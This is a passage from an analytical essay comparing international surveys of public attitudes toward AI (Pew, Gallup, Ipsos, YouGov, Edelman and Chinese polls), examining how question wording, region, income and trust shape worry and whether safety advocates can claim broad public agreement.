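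Yet the different lists of countries cannot explain why the surveys disagree about a country that appears on both. Canada probably does, since Diego-Rosell named it among the Western countries that rank near the top for worry. Half of Canadians told Pew they were more concerned than excited, but Canada is not among the three countries where Gallup found negative feelings more common than positive ones. For Canada at least, differences in the questions must explain most of the disagreement.

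Wording affects the overall verdict least in the United States. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys of Americans and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. The wording still changed the size of the groups. Only 9% chose the positive answer in both Pew's and Gallup's American surveys, and Roser notes that people readily choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one. Advocates can therefore say that Americans lean towards worry without choosing a convenient question, but they can't yet say the same of most other countries.

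### Two feelings at once in India

The Ipsos figures for India show how little a single percentage can reveal about mixed feelings. In 2026, 63% of Indian respondents agreed that AI products make them nervous, and 79% agreed that these products make them excited. The two figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents must have agreed with both, and at most 63% could have.

If the overlap in India is as small as possible, 42% of people feel both excited and nervous, 37% are only excited, 21% are only nervous, and nobody feels neither. If it is as large as possible, 63% feel both, 16% are only excited, nobody is only nervous, and 21% feel neither. In both cases, the share who are only excited is 16 points larger than the share who are only nervous, which is the difference between the original figures of 79% excited and 63% nervous.

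Ipsos asks whether people are nervous about AI and whether they are excited about it, but not which feeling is stronger. In India, nearly two-thirds say they are nervous and nearly four-fifths say they are excited, so many people must feel both. An advocate could cite the first figure and a technology company the second. Pew's question might sort people with both feelings quite differently, since they could still be mostly excited.

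The worldwide averages of 50% nervous and 51% excited tell us even less about overlap. They could mean that almost everyone is either nervous or excited but not both, or that half the population feels both and nearly everyone else feels neither. India's figures are evidence against two separate camps, as are those from a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In that study, 68% were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, so at least 29% must have been both.

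### Worry about AI and worry about catastrophe

None of these headline questions mentions extinction, loss of control or superintelligence. They measure the broadest kind of agreement, which is unease about AI in general. Pew counts someone who fears that AI will kill everyone together with someone who is tired of fake product reviews if both answer "more concerned than excited". Advocates' claim to speak for the public is plausible only if there is some unease, but unease alone doesn't show that anyone shares their particular fear.

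The balance between hope and worry is also a poor measure of agreement, because people can agree with the advocates without disliking AI overall. Several chief executives of AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023, and they would presumably have called themselves excited as well as concerned. Gallup's finding that positive feelings lead in 34 countries counts against the cruder claim that the world's people have turned against AI, but it is compatible with widespread fear of catastrophe. The share of people in each country who said yes to "worried" is a more useful measure of agreement than the balance of feelings.

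Pew's "equally" group, who are as excited as they are concerned, causes a similar difficulty because either side can count them. In the 2025 survey, an advocate could add them to the mainly concerned and claim about three-quarters of the public, while a company could add them to the mainly excited and claim nearly three-fifths. Neither sum is dishonest, but both are rough because they add medians. It is safest to say that about a third of adults in the median country were mainly concerned and that many more had some concern.

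Ipsos's question is the least related to the advocates' concerns. Ipsos asks about AI products and services, which people mostly encounter as apps, but the systems that advocates fear most are not yet on sale. A low level of worry would do little to refute the advocates, because someone who is calm about a shopping assistant might still be alarmed by a description of superintelligence.

Feelings about AI may also reflect feelings about life in general. Diego-Rosell offered this as one possible reason why Egypt and Palestine stand out in Gallup's results, since people who already live with a lot of stress may bring it to any question about the future. Gallup's data cannot separate that stress from worry about AI itself. Palestinians' answers may therefore partly reflect the war, which is a reason for caution in counting them among the publics that share the advocates' worry.

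In Pew's 2025 survey, older adults, women, people with less education and people who used the internet less were especially likely to be mainly concerned about AI. In Greece, 59% of adults aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. In Britain, the figures were 47% for women and 32% for men. Safety advocates worry because they know a great deal about AI, but in many countries people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited about it than those who had heard less. On jobs, however, TechSpot reports more pessimism among people with high awareness of AI.

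Gallup found that frequent users of AI generally trusted it more and worried about it less. If using AI makes people comfortable with it, the advocates' potential support may shrink as the technology spreads. But people who were already comfortable with AI may use it more. Diego-Rosell called the direction of causation "the biggest unanswered question".

### Trends since 2022

Nervousness about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. Ipsos found that 39% of people were nervous about AI products in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The figure was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). In 2026 it was 50%. Ipsos has changed its list of countries slightly over the years, so a two-point change means very little, but a 13-point rise is too large to dismiss for that reason.

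OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, between the first two of those surveys. Ipsos did its 2023 interviews in May and June, around the time when the Center for AI Safety published its statement and newspapers were full of warnings about extinction, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the warnings and how much from ChatGPT. The standstill since 2023 is easier to interpret. Advocates have campaigned continuously and AI has become far more capable, yet the share of people who are nervous has barely changed. This fits the complaint by Trippenbach and colleagues that extinction warnings have not mobilised the public. It also counts against the simplest version of the idea that people worry less about AI as they become familiar with it, because many more people use AI now than in 2023 and nervousness hasn't fallen much.

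The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes nervousness about AI as "growing". That is fair for 2024 to 2025, but "flat" is more accurate for 2023 to 2026. The review also says that majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, another sign that many nervous people have not turned against the technology.

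Pew's longest series covers only Americans. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited about AI, and by June 2026, 52% were, while only 9% were more excited than concerned, according to the survey firm SSRS. Most of that rise came between 2022 and 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* shows a change that the overall figure now doesn't show, with concern rising and excitement falling among the youngest American adults. The share of Americans who expect fewer jobs has also risen by seven points in two years.

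Outside the United States, Pew has only two data points. The median share of people who are "more concerned" rose from 34% to 37%, but the first figure covers 25 countries and the second 37, so the change in countries could explain the whole increase. Comparisons within a single country are more reliable, and they show concern growing in some places. АПН reports that young people account for the increase, most clearly in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Older people are still more concerned, but the gap is narrowing. Gallup has no trend data yet because it first asked these questions worldwide in 2026.

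## How Asian, African and Latin American publics differ from Western ones

The usual summary of these surveys is that the West fears AI and the rest of the world welcomes it. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes people in Asia and Latin America as more likely to be excited about AI products, and people in Europe and North America as more likely to be nervous. Diego-Rosell also singled out Western countries for high levels of worry. If the summary is right, advocates who claim to speak for humanity will have trouble meeting the test of spread, because most people live outside the West.

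The regional averages from the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor support only half of it.

| Region | Nervous about AI products | Excited about AI products | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 52% | 64% | +12 |
| Latin America | 47% | 56% | +9 |
| Europe | 50% | 39% | −11 |
| North America | 65% | 29% | −36 |

Europeans are slightly less nervous about AI than people in Asia-Pacific. Outside North America, the regions differ by only five points in nervousness but by 25 points in excitement. Europe stands out for its low excitement, and only North America is unusually nervous. Ipsos's description of Europeans is accurate if it means that they are more often nervous than excited, but not if it means that they are more nervous than people in Asia-Pacific.

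North America here presumably means the United States and Canada, since Ipsos normally counts Mexico as part of Latin America. Advocates rely heavily on American polls, so they are generalising from one of the most worried publics in the world.

The table may make this correction look slightly stronger than it is. In Asia-Pacific the two feelings add up to 116%, and in Europe to only 89%, so at least 16% of people in Asia-Pacific must have agreed with both statements, while at least 11% of Europeans agreed with neither. Some of that difference could come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. If this habit added ten points to both Asian figures and nothing to the European ones, nervousness in Asia-Pacific would really be 42%, eight points below Europe's, and the usual summary would look more accurate. Excitement would really be 54%, still well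 above Europe's 39%. The claim that Asians are more hopeful than Europeans is therefore safer than the claim that the two are equally nervous.

### Europe and the English-speaking countries

Western publics also differ among themselves. An August 2025 YouGov survey of nine countries found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In the four English-speaking countries, 25% to 28% thought AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 42% of Danes and 49% of Spaniards. Overall, 37% of Spaniards were positive about AI and 21% were negative, while in Britain and the United States 25% were positive and 38% to 39% were negative. In every country, at least a third of people gave neither answer.

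Young and Mendez's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds a similar divide in Ipsos' 2026 data. Canada, Australia and Great Britain, like the United States, are more nervous and less excited about AI than other countries. A majority of Americans called AI's impact on society today mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. Americans were also the most likely of all 32 publics to think AI will make their country's economy worse.

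Italy does not fit the division by language. In Pew's 2025 survey, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), it was the only country where concern was as common as in the United States. Pew Research Center also lists Greece among the countries where about half of adults were mainly concerned. Yet when YouGov asked what effect AI had had so far on job security, the net score (positive answers minus negative ones) was +6 in Italy, compared with −56 in Britain.

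The difference in questions could explain this. YouGov asked about AI's effects up to now, whereas Pew asked how people feel about its increased use in daily life. An Italian who has seen little harm so far may still dislike AI's growing use. The pollsters also recruited respondents differently. YouGov's online panel would miss Italians who rarely use the internet, a group Pew found to be more worried in many countries. Whatever the reason, continental Europe is calmer on YouGov's questions but not on every question.

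The nine publics agree most about employment, and in all of them most people worry more about others' jobs than about their own. The most common answer in each country, given by 45% to 66% of people, was that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. Britons and Australians were the most likely to say so. But between 67% and 80% of workers in each country said they weren't worried about AI's effect on their current job. The English-speaking countries again differed from the continental ones when YouGov asked about future careers, which worried 33% to 36% of people in the former and 21% to 28% in the latter.

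Attitudes also depend on what people think AI is being used for. All nine publics judged its effect to be positive in health care and negative in news, democracy and dating. Germans were far more positive than the others about AI in transport and in fighting crime. An advocate would have trouble finding a single "Western view" of AI even among these rich and mostly neighbouring countries.

YouGov's survey did not cover Central Europe, but Pew's included Hungary. The share of people there who worry about AI has grown, and about half expect it to eliminate jobs, according to *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026).

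### Asia

Southeast Asians best fit the picture of a hopeful non-Western public. Stanford HAI reports that in the 2025 Ipsos survey, more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI products to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. More people in these countries were excited than nervous. Excitement was highest in Indonesia and China, where fewer than half of respondents were nervous.

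India is harder to classify. Only 19% of Indians told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, which Axios lists as one of the lowest figures anywhere. But in the 2026 Ipsos survey, Indians were almost as nervous about AI products as North Americans. The main difference was that Indians were also excited. Nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country Ipsos surveyed, while excitement rose by two.

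Only 19% of Indians told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI, but the other 81% aren't necessarily calm, since those who knew little about AI may have given no answer. An advocate could still reasonably use the Ipsos figures for India to argue that worry has spread beyond the West, provided they also mentioned the excitement Ipsos found there.

South Korea had the lowest share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, at 16%. South Koreans are also excited about AI products, but they are among the most pessimistic publics in the world about AI's effect on jobs. Both views are reasonable, and a single score for "optimism" would hide one of them.

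Japan is rich and democratic, yet its people are among the least nervous in the Ipsos survey, so it doesn't fit the pattern of rich countries being more nervous about AI. But people who disagree that AI products make them nervous don't necessarily welcome AI, and may simply not feel strongly about it.

### Latin America

Latin Americans are the least nervous about AI of the four Ipsos regions, but Brazilians are among the most concerned in Pew's survey. In 2025 about half of Brazilian adults were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, a share similar to those in Australia and the United States. Brazil, with more than 200 million people, is a large exception to the generalization that people in middle-income countries are relaxed about AI.

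Ipsos and Pew may get different results partly because they reach different people. Ipsos surveys people online, whereas Pew interviewed Brazilians in person. In a separate Ipsos survey of Latin Americans, published by the philanthropic organisation Luminate, people with high incomes and people with high levels of education were the most comfortable with using AI in their daily routines (57% and 55% respectively). If online surveys include too many such people, they will make a country look calmer about AI than it is.

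That survey also suggests that comfort with AI and worry about it can go together. The same richer and better educated groups were the most likely to see AI as a threat to elections and to the fight against inequality. Across the whole sample, 54% opposed using AI for certain decisions in public services, so evidently not all Latin Americans who like AI in their own lives want their governments to rely on it.

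Latinobarómetro, a long-running opinion survey, is the best source for a wider view of Latin America. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used its results from 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023 to study fear of losing jobs to AI and robots, with answers from over 48,000 people in 16 countries. Ipsos covered only six Latin American countries in 2025, and Pew covered only Argentina, Brazil and Mexico.

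Cremaschi and colleagues found that education and political orientation were the most consistent predictors of fear. They also sorted respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. Both analyses show differences between individuals, which comparisons of national averages can't. But the survey question was about robots taking jobs, so the answers don't show whether Peruvians worry about losing control of AI, and three of the four waves came before ChatGPT.

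### Africa

None of the four regions in the Ipsos table is African. South Africa was the only African country in the 2025 Ipsos survey, and Pew that year covered Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Claims about what "Africans" think of AI therefore rest on a few of the continent's 54 countries, and English is an official language in nearly all of those surveyed.

Most of the available results show optimism about AI. Nigeria and Ghana were among the few countries that leaned towards excitement in Pew's 2026 survey, though the leads may have been too small to be reliable. Researchers writing on the South African technology site Stuff surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten countries across Africa and South Asia, and nearly 80% expected AI to improve education and learning. They contrast this with richer countries, where debate often concerns lost jobs, misinformation and mental health. Their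 sample averages fewer than 200 people per country and excludes everyone over 35, so it is weak evidence about any particular country.

Egypt is the clearest African exception, as one of the three countries where Gallup found more negative than positive feelings. Hope in Nigeria and Ghana doesn't tell us much about opinion in Egypt, the Democratic Republic of Congo or Ethiopia.

Better evidence of African opinion on AI would be valuable, and Afrobarometer could collect it, since it regularly surveys people across the continent, including in countries that commercial pollsters ignore. But its *Africans are increasingly online* (2026), based on a telephone survey in seven countries, covers the related subject of digital safety. It reports that 82% of respondents often get news from social media, so what is said about AI there is likely to reach many Africans who use the internet.

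Surveys cover too little of Africa to settle the argument about Western priorities. Orembo and Oladimeji said that Africans have more pressing concerns than the dangers that safety institutes study. Results from Nigeria and Ghana, where people are hopeful about AI, fit that complaint but can't confirm it for the whole continent. Advocates who claim African support have even less evidence, since the few national results available show little sign of it.

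### The same divide before ChatGPT

The gap in hope predates ChatGPT, so it can't be a reaction to chatbots alone. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Most of the team worked for Google, which develops AI, and Ipsos ran the survey through online panels. Respondents who had heard of AI said whether they thought it would be good or bad for society in the long term. All respondents also described in their own words the feelings that the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, and coders sorted these answers into themes.

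| Country | Mostly good for society | Mostly bad for society | Gave a worried answer | Gave an excited answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 18% | 14% | 31% | 17% |
| Canada | 20% | 15% | 33% | 14% |
| United States | 21% | 17% | 30% | 15% |
| France | 18% | 14% | 31% | 10% |
| South Korea | 23% | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Brazil | 38% | 7% | 21% | 23% |
| India | 51% | 8% | 9% | 36% |
| Nigeria | 37% | 4% | 11% | 25% |

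People in Brazil, India and Nigeria were much more likely to expect AI to be mostly good. But in all of the eight countries except India, the most common answer was that AI could be good or bad, depending on what happens. Even in the worried countries, few people in 2019 had decided that AI would be harmful.

Several of today's unusual results had already appeared in 2019. Brazilians were the most worried of the three poorer publics, and six years later Pew found half of them mainly concerned. South Koreans rarely sounded worried or excited. They were the most likely to call AI useful, and they talked about convenience. Many South Koreans now agree when Ipsos asks whether AI products make them excited, but Ipsos supplies that word, while in 2019 they chose their own.

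French opinion resembled that of English-speaking countries in 2019 and that of continental Europe in YouGov's 2025 survey. Either French opinion became more positive relative to the others, or the division by language depends on the question. The two surveys asked different things, so it is impossible to tell which.

The samples probably exaggerated the contrast with poorer countries. Kelley and colleagues warn that their panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria tended to be urban and did not represent the general population. In India, 70% of respondents were men, and the average age was 30, compared with 44 in the United States. Indian panels are also known in the survey industry for social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that will please the questioner. However, Kelley and colleagues note that the World Risk Poll, a much broader survey from the same year, also found more favourable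 views of AI in Asia than in the West.

The eight publics were alike in wanting technology companies to be careful, and this included people who were hopeful about AI. Across the whole sample, 82% thought it very or extremely important that large technology companies weigh the pros and cons before releasing new technologies.

### National income and age

National income is the explanation with the most data behind it. One chapter of Pew's 2026 report, by Lippert and three co-authors, is titled "Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries". *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries are also more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce jobs. A plausible reason is that people in rich countries have more office jobs to lose, while people in poorer ones hope AI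 will bring them teachers and doctors they lack.

Yet income does not predict attitudes to AI in some countries. Brazilians are more worried than South Koreans or Japanese people, though Brazil is much poorer than either country. Singaporeans are far more enthusiastic than Europeans, even though Singapore is richer than most of Europe.

Within countries, higher income also appears to go with less worry about AI, the opposite of the pattern between countries. Pew found in 2025 that people with less education were especially likely to be mainly concerned, and Luminate's richer respondents were the most comfortable with AI. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 70% of high-income workers said AI had saved them time, compared with 54% of low-income workers. This suggests that being well off does not itself make individuals worry.

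People in rich countries can be more worried about AI overall than people in poor countries, even if the poor worry more than the well off within each country. In an invented example, a rich country's population is 80% well off and 20% poor. If 45% of the well off and 70% of the poor worry about AI, 50% of the country is worried overall. A poor country's population is 20% well off and 80% poor. If 15% of the well off and 35% of the poor worry, the overall figure is 31%. Some other difference between the countries must account for the gap, so inferring from the national totals that money makes a person anxious would be a mistake, which statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

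Age differences don't seem to explain the gap between countries, even though Nigeria and India have young populations and Pew found in 2025 that older people were more likely to be worried. According to Stanford HAI, the University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 47 countries still found differences between countries after controlling for age and education. That study was largely about trust in AI and its use at work, so the result may not apply exactly to worry.

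Being young is also becoming a less reliable predictor of optimism about AI. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 55% of Americans under 30 were mainly concerned about AI, slightly more than among all American adults. In YouGov's survey, 40% to 49% of people aged 18 to 29 in the English-speaking countries worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 23% to 38% in continental Europe. Young American adults seem to expect quite different things from AI than the young adults surveyed in Africa and South Asia.

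### Expected gains and trust in government

Perhaps people welcome AI where they expect to benefit from it. Stanford HAI reports that respondents in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were relatively optimistic about AI's effects on their own jobs and the job market, while North Americans and Europeans were less so. In the United States, 33% thought AI would make their job better, compared with an average of 40% across the countries surveyed.

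Expecting AI to do good is a large part of being hopeful about it, so saying that Indonesians are hopeful because they expect benefits does little more than describe their hope in detail. An explanation based on something other than opinion, such as how fast wages have been growing, would be more informative.

South Koreans again don't fit the pattern, because they are excited about AI products but expect AI to be bad for jobs. Fear for their own jobs doesn't explain Americans' pessimism either. Young and Mendez found that American workers were less likely than workers worldwide to think that AI would replace them. Americans seem to be pessimistic about their country more than about their own prospects.

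Young and Mendez suggest that the belief is distrust. They think AI feeds Americans' conviction that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". The international figures are at least consistent with this. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey that Stanford HAI cites. The average is 54%, and the share reaches 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore, both countries where people are also excited about AI. It makes sense that people would worry less about a powerful technology if they thought someone competent was in charge.

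This evidence is again a correlation between countries. To show that distrust makes individuals worry, researchers would need to find that distrustful Americans worry more than trusting Americans with similar incomes and politics, and preferably that people become more worried after losing trust. Even a strong correlation within one country could arise because people who already dislike AI may judge the government harshly for permitting it. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, could also explain the correlation between countries. Countries where it is more common would report both more trust and more excitement, even if neither affected the other.

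If the distrust explanation is correct, the publics most likely to share advocates' worry are also the least likely to trust governments to carry out the remedies advocates propose.

### Use of AI and media coverage

Gallup found that people who often use AI tend to worry about it less. This might explain national differences if people in more hopeful countries use AI more, as they appear to do at work. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly use AI, compared with about half in most European and North American countries.

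But Stanford HAI points out that this conflicts with data on whole populations, which show that AI use rises with national income. The employees were surveyed online, and those in Nigeria were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. Richer countries also tend to be more worried about AI, even though people who use it more are likely to be less worried than others in their own country. Differences in AI use therefore can't explain the divide between rich and poor countries unless the population data are badly wrong.

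The benefits people get from AI may affect their opinion of it more than how often they use it. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time, compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries. However, workers who like AI may also be more inclined to say it saves them time.

Media coverage is the explanation most relevant to safety advocates, who work hard to influence it. Kelley and colleagues noted that worry was the leading theme in Australia, Canada and the United States, and linked this to claims that the press and popular culture there stress AI's dangers. Their respondents mentioned the Terminator films and "robot overlords". A shared language might also explain why the English-speaking countries in YouGov's survey gave such similar answers, since Australians and Canadians read and watch a lot of American and British material.

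The evidence that media coverage explains these differences is weak. Kelley and colleagues did not measure coverage in the eight countries, and the research they cite has mixed findings. One analysis of the New York Times found that its articles about AI were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. France was as worried as the English-speaking countries in 2019, although most French people get their news in French. Nigerians, Ghanaians and many Indians can follow the same English-language news and films as Australians but are far more hopeful.

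A fair test of whether warnings make people worry would compare people in the same country who had seen different coverage, ideally assigned at random. If the test showed that they do, it would help explain why North Americans are so nervous. Advocates could then take some credit for public concern, but they would find it harder to present that concern as an independent endorsement of their views.

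## Public opinion in China

About one person in six lives in China, so an advocate who claims to speak for humanity is claiming to speak for them too. Chinese companies also build some of the world's most capable AI systems, and an international limit on superintelligence would achieve little if they ignored it. In June 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published essays describing China and the United States as the two big AI powers. The two countries' presidents had agreed in May to open government talks on AI.

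Some advocates think China could be persuaded. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American group that campaigns against superintelligence, points to the AI safety institute that China founded in June 2025. Andrew Yao, one of the scientists who lead it, has called for attention to existential risks. But his views are not evidence of Chinese public opinion.

Several other surveys that advocates might cite leave China out. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in other countries whether they trusted China to regulate AI, but it interviewed nobody in China. YouGov's nine-country survey and the eight-country survey that Kelley and colleagues conducted in 2019 also excluded China.

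### Excitement and trust

Ipsos finds that Chinese respondents are among the most enthusiastic about AI of any country it surveys. In its AI Monitor (2026), 83% said they were excited about AI products and 40% said they were nervous, so at least 23% were both. Stanford HAI reports that the share of Chinese respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The University of Melbourne and KPMG study found a smaller majority in China, where 69% said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% in the United States, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026).

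In October 2025, the public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries, including China. The table gives some results from Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025).

| | China | Brazil | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 87% | 67% | 39% | 36% | 32% |
| Embrace its growing use | 54% | 35% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
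| Think generative AI will improve most people's work lives, not harm them | 71% | 62% | 51% | 42% | 40% |
| Think people like them will be left behind | 26% | 32% | 49% | 58% | 54% |

Edelman's 87% figure for trust in AI includes anyone who scored AI at six or more out of nine, and Chinese respondents gave high scores to almost everyone they were asked about. For example, 84% trusted online influencers to tell the truth about generative AI, compared with 27% of Americans. Part of the gap in trust may therefore reflect a habit of generous scoring. But for the last two rows of the table, respondents had to choose between two opposite statements. Generous scoring can't inflate those results, and Chinese respondents were the most hopeful there too.

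Edelman's figure for trust in AI in China also varies widely. It was 78% in November 2023, 72% in Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), and 87% in the October survey a few months later. The American figure stayed between 30% and 32% throughout. The rise from 72% to 87% is too large to be sampling error in surveys of 1,000 people. Either Chinese opinion changed quickly or the surveys aren't fully comparable, so it seems safer to say that well over two-thirds trust AI than to rely on the latest number.

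People can trust AI without trusting it completely or having chosen it. In the Ipsos survey, 79% of Chinese respondents said they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share among the Asian and Pacific countries that Ipsos compared. Among Chinese people who told Edelman that they trust AI, 85% agreed that generative AI was being forced on them whether they wanted it or not, compared with 48% of Americans who trust AI. Generous scoring could also have raised the 85% figure, so it is hard to know how much resentment it reflects.

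### Fear of catastrophe

Two Chinese studies ask about extinction or loss of control, one of students and one of adults in general.

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students in April 2024. The sample was split almost equally between Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. They recruited students through two online platforms, both called Treehole, each open only to current students of one university, and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. About 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7% disagreed.

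About 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, 64% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. The question asked how worried they were, but Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement, so it is unclear whether the 17% measures worry or belief. When students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023.

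Yet the same students took existential risk fairly seriously when they compared it with AI's other harms. Surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first choices, at 27%. Existential risk came second, ahead of misinformation and inequality, but fell to third, behind misinformation, when Corvino and Li also counted lower choices. The students may think AI is an unlikely way for humanity to end but still consider that possibility one of the worst things about AI.

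These students may well help run China one day, but their answers are weak evidence of what farmers or factory workers think now. They also chose whether to take part, so they may not be representative even of students at the two universities.

*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua's CISS, uses a broader sample. The centre surveyed 2,000 mainland adults online in July and September 2025, with quotas for gender, age, region, and urban or rural residence. Respondents rated the threat to China from 17 security challenges, two of which concerned AI, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

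One AI item was "uncontrolled" general and super AI becoming a reality, which is close to what advocates mean by loss of control. It averaged 2.86, just below the middle of the scale, and ranked thirteenth. About 30% of respondents rated it a high or very high threat, and about 38% rated it low or very low. The published percentages for this item add up to nearly 103%, so small differences between them are not meaningful. The other AI item, the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields, averaged 3.05 and ranked seventh. Strategic competition with the United States ranked first, at 3.60.

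CISS respondents rated uncontrolled AI higher than nuclear war, which averaged 2.66, whereas the students had put AI below nuclear war. This is probably because the students were asked about what could kill everyone, while the CISS respondents were asked about threats to China. Someone who thinks nuclear war would be the surest way to end humanity may still rate it a small threat because they don't expect one.

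The 30% figure is probably the most useful one for the agreement test in China, because it comes from a fairly broad sample and the question is about a danger that advocates campaign on. But it doesn't show how many people fear extinction, because uncontrolled AI could badly harm a country without causing human extinction.

### Support for a pause and for regulation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Within days, *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, polled 566 people across China about the letter. People often quote the 27% who supported the pause, but respondents could also choose other answers.

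| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% |
| Pause all research on large AI models for six months | 5.65% |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% |

The four answers account for about 93% of respondents, and the published analysis doesn't explain the other 7%. Adding the first two rows gives 33% in favour of some kind of pause, slightly more than the share opposed.

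People in the last row, who think a pause wouldn't work, may still wish that it would, so neither side can fairly claim them. An opponent who reports that only 27% supported a pause leaves out both the people who wanted a stricter one and the people who objected only on practical grounds. Some respondents wrote that truly stopping was impossible, and others that a six-month halt would be just for show. Supporters of a pause wrote about unemployment and misuse, but also about loss of control, the enslavement of humanity and the destruction of the world. At least a few Chinese people described the advocates' fears in their own words, though they presumably got those fears from the letter.

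The respondents were an unusual group. Many worked in AI, and 92% had already heard of large AI models just four months after ChatGPT's release. The poll's lead author, Yi Zeng, now helps lead China's AI safety institute, and MIRI approves of him as a scientist who takes the dangers of superhuman AI seriously.

A year later, Corvino and Li asked their students about a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI, and 35% were in favour and 43% against. The share in favour was about the same as in 2023, but the students had no option to say they doubted a pause would work, and some of the doubters may have answered "disagree". American polls from 2023 that Corvino and Li cite found between 51% and 61% in favour, so support for a pause looks weaker in these Chinese samples.

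Regulation was far more popular. In the 2023 poll, 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, as did 83% of those who opposed the pause. Of the students, 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 6% disagreed.

The 85% figure is hard to interpret because a student who disagreed would have been saying that the Chinese government should not control something, on a survey that collected WeChat accounts for payment. Corvino and Li concede that the answer matches what the government wants, but note that support for regulation is also high in the United States. Researchers could check the result by asking the same students whether the government should regulate something harmless, such as furniture. If 80% said yes, the 85% figure would be very weak evidence of their views on AI in particular.

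"Regulation" may also mean something different in China. The New York Times reports that the rules there require AI companies to block politically sensitive content and stop users from becoming dependent on AI companions. A student who supports such rules doesn't necessarily support the safety tests and licences that ControlAI wants. The students are closer to advocates on foreign policy, since 61% rejected the idea that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

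### Competing explanations for Chinese optimism

The simplest explanation is that AI has been useful. The New York Times reports that driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities, medical chatbots save people from queuing at hospitals, and most of the leading models are free. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) also puts everyday benefits first, followed by legal safeguards and a society accustomed to rapid change. Xinhua is the state news agency and has strong reason to prefer this account, but the Times's reporting supports much of it. If this explanation is right, Chinese respondents are judging products they know rather than superintelligence.

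Others put more weight on the state. 凤凰网's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Bloomberg's view that the Chinese and American publics differ mainly in whether they expect to share in AI's benefits and whether they believe technology companies obey the government. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because the government wouldn't allow harmful ones.

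Trust in state control would explain how the students could be so hopeful about AI and still want it regulated. Their optimism would then depend on that control, and they might agree with advocates that unsupervised AI is dangerous. Edelman asked respondents in the other four countries whether they trusted government leaders or regulators to tell the truth about AI, but it didn't ask those in China.

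Respondents may also be careful about what they tell pollsters. The New York Times reports that Chinese censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement. This could lead people to hide their worries, which a truly anonymous survey would largely prevent. It could also keep them from hearing bad news, in which case their optimism would be sincere and anonymity would make no difference.

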